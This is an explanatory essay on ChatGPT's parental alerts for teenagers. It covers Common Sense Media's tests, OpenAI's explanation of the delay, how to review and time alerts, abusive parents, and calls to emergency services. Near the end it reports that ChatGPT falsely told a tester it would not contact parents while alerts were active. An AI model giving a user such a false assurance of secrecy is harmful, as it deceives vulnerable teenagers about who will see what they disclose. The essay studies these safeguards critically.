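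OpenAI's published evaluations don't fill this gap. OpenAI announced in August that its system cards would include tests of how its models handle difficult cases involving under-18s, covering self-harm, eating disorders, violence, age-restricted goods and sexual content. These tests measure what the model writes, as does the 99% compliance that the company reported for long simulated conversations about self-harm. A model could pass every test even if the alert system failed, because software outside the conversation and a human team decide whether to contact a parent.

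### Human review

Sending a flagged conversation to a human reviewer requires no identity data, and the reviewer may recognize a false alarm, such as a disturbing speech that comes from a school play. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* found that apps involving licensed professionals are safer than those that rely on AI alone.

If the account has no linked parent, a reviewer could still have the chatbot offer a more specific referral. An expert in the study by Yu and colleagues suggested letting the user chat directly with a human professional. This would work for an anonymous teenager, who could decide how much to reveal.

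Review takes a lot of staff time on a large service. Spending ten minutes on each of the 114,100 flagged users in the earlier example would take about 19,000 hours, a week's work for about 475 full-time reviewers. Review is also intrusive, since most of those users weren't at risk. OpenAI protects some of teenagers' privacy by not sending transcripts to parents, but its own staff see at least part of the conversation.

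A company could limit this by showing reviewers only the flagged messages and the context needed to interpret them, labelled with a random code. It could keep the parent's contact details in a separate system and release them only after a reviewer decides to send an alert. Neither detection nor the reviewer's decision would then use identity data.

### Testing the alerts

To test parental alerts, Common Sense Media created more than a dozen free ChatGPT accounts with no history and linked each to a parent account before the first conversation. Testers played four invented teenagers, aged 13 to 17, who explicitly disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating in every session. The sessions lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and no parent account received an alert.

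The testers did receive four alerts in their broader tests, which ran for weeks:

| | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Registered to a 13-year-old | Another, also registered to a 13-year-old |
| Prompts | 990 | 450 |
| Prompts that warranted a crisis resource | 541 | 251 |
| Alerts | 2 | 2 |
| Delay | Three hours and three days after the first crisis disclosure | Within an hour of testing on the subject |

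One alert can cover many messages, so four alerts for 792 serious prompts does not mean a recall of half a percent. Still, the testers kept writing about the same subjects after the two post-launch alerts, and OpenAI repeated neither. Those two alerts also omitted the time of the conversation, so a parent couldn't tell whether the crisis had happened ten minutes or three days earlier.

Common Sense Media concluded that alerts depend on a history of sensitive conversations, not on the severity of what a teenager writes. If so, a teenager who had used ChatGPT for homework for months and then disclosed a crisis for the first time would be no better protected than the new accounts.

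OpenAI offered another explanation, telling the testers that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can be sent. It later updated its help page to mention a wait of up to a few hours. According to Geo News, an OpenAI spokesperson said that most of the testing might have finished before the controls were active, and attributed the delay to security and scale. Common Sense Media found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. None had produced an alert, so it stood by its interpretation.

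The testers' reply answers OpenAI only in part. Tests on accounts still in the waiting period don't measure how well the active system works, and the published assessment doesn't give the number of accounts that had been linked for longer. If alerts normally worked in half of such conversations, the chance of getting no alerts would be only about one in 64 with six active accounts, but one in four with two. A list of how long each account had been linked would help settle the matter.

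OpenAI's explanation also weakens the claim that alerts depend on an account's history. The accounts that produced alerts had more sensitive conversations in their history, but they had probably been linked for longer too, so the test can't separate the two causes. One alert may not fit the claim, because the testers date it to 28 August, three days after post-launch testing began. That account had weeks of history only if they had used it earlier. The testers could check the claim better by linking new accounts, using them only for homework for several days, and then disclosing a crisis.

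Even if OpenAI is right, the waiting period is a serious weakness. A parent may well link accounts because something already seems wrong, and the teenager could be most at risk that same evening. The testers received no late alerts, so OpenAI apparently doesn't review conversations from the waiting period once the link is active. It could do so, or at least tell parents on screen that alerts haven't started.

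Much faster alerts are possible. Common Sense Media reports that when it tested mental health apps designed for teenagers, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. Those apps have far fewer users and exist for this purpose, so ChatGPT may not be able to match them. Tom Seigel, who directs the institute that ran the ChatGPT tests, told Indiana Public Media (*ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk*) that teenagers should not use the product until the promised features work, because it provides a "false sense of safety". This is a particular danger with alerts, since a parent who receives no alert may conclude that nothing is wrong.

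### When should a company tell a parent?

In interviews by Yu and colleagues, parents and experts disagreed about what counts as high risk and what should trigger an alert. Parents tended to treat a single mention of suicide or flirtation as high risk, and many also wanted alerts about sex, drugs and bullying. Experts paid more attention to repetition and duration. They would mostly limit alerts to crises and suggest a helpline or a professional to teenagers who are not in crisis.

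The experts' preference for patterns somewhat supports considering an account's history, but it doesn't justify ignoring an explicit first disclosure. One expert said any mention of suicide should be reported, as it would be in a counselling session. Another would respond to a passing mention by suggesting a hotline, and notify parents if the mentions became a pattern. These views are compatible if the company acts on either severity or repetition. A stated plan could trigger an immediate alert, while repeated but vague remarks about being worthless could lead to a review after a week or two.

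Both groups wanted alerts to include context and advice on how to start a conversation, without simply handing over the transcript. OpenAI's alerts include a brief description of the type of concern and may include support resources. Adding the time and the number of previous warnings would help a parent judge the urgency without revealing what the teenager wrote.

#### A parent may be the source of the harm

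One of the invented teenagers in the ChatGPT test was a 14-year-old girl whose mother had died and who lived with an abusive father. In one prompt, the testers, apparently writing as her, warned that her father would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. They counted the lack of an alert against OpenAI, but for a real girl in that position, sending an alert could have been more harmful than not sending one.

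Practitioners described the same problem to Cha and colleagues. One criticised a reply that advised a child without enough food to talk to a parent, because addiction might be why there was no food. The researchers note that a guardian who receives alerts could even be the perpetrator. A classifier for suicide risk would not detect this, so the monitor also needs to look for signs that the teenager fears the linked parent. A reviewer who finds such signs should be able to withhold the alert and direct the teenager to a child protection service or another adult.

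OpenAI allows each teenager only one linked parent or guardian. Adults can use a separate feature, Trusted Contact, to choose someone whom OpenAI may notify about a suicide risk. If teenagers could name a second adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, reviewers could contact that person when a parent seems unsafe. OpenAI would have to hold more identity data, namely that adult's contact details, but the teenager would have chosen to provide them.

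#### Teenagers may stop confiding

In the Family Online Safety Institute's survey, 81% of teenage chatbot users and 89% of parents said it would be helpful to warn parents when a teenager asks a concerning question. Among the teenagers, 84% said they would be comfortable with a parent checking their chat history.

Experts in the study by Yu and colleagues were much more doubtful. One argued that no young person would willingly use a platform that logged every conversation for parents, and another warned that automatic alerts could damage trust. The two findings needn't conflict, because the survey asked about chatbots in general, which most respondents use for facts and schoolwork, and a teenager can approve of warnings in principle without wanting one about herself. The minority who didn't call warnings helpful may include many of the teenagers with the most to hide or fear.

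As an invented example, suppose 100 teenagers would tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts if they believed the conversation was private. If the possibility of an alert keeps 30 of them silent, and the company alerts the parents of 80% of the other 70, then 56 families receive a warning they would otherwise have missed. But the 30 who stay silent get no helpline number, and their parents get no alert. Whether the alerts are an improvement depends on how many of the 56 families respond well and how much danger the 30 teenagers are in, and nobody appears to have measured either.

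Helpline referrals avoid most of this drawback and are nearly as popular as alerts. In the survey, 79% of teenagers called them helpful. They are therefore a good response to less serious signals, while alerts are easier to justify when a teenager has described a plan or repeatedly stated an intent to act.

A company should also be honest about what it might do. ChatGPT told one of Common Sense Media's testers that it would not contact parents, even though the account was linked and alerts were on. A teenager who believed this and then saw her mother receive an alert might never again confide in a chatbot or in the adult who linked the accounts. A classifier could detect such false promises of secrecy from a single reply, and OpenAI could prevent them by giving ChatGPT accurate information about the account's settings.

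### Calling the emergency services

When OpenAI introduced parental controls, it said it was working out when to contact the police or other emergency services, for example if it detected an imminent threat to life and couldn't reach a parent. Its current help page on parental controls doesn't describe such a step for self-harm. The page says the alerts are not real-time monitoring and tells parents to call emergency services themselves if someone may be in immediate danger.

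A company would usually know too little about an unidentified user to send help. An IP address may reveal the user's city but not their home address, and a VPN can hide even the city. Collecting every user's home address in case of an emergency would greatly reduce privacy and rarely help.

A mistake would also do more harm here than at any earlier step, since police officers could arrive at the home of someone who was writing a horror story. A company should therefore require a human reviewer to find a stated intention, a plan and a time before calling emergency services. If the company doesn't know where the user is, the chatbot can offer to connect her to a crisis line, where she can decide whether to share her location.
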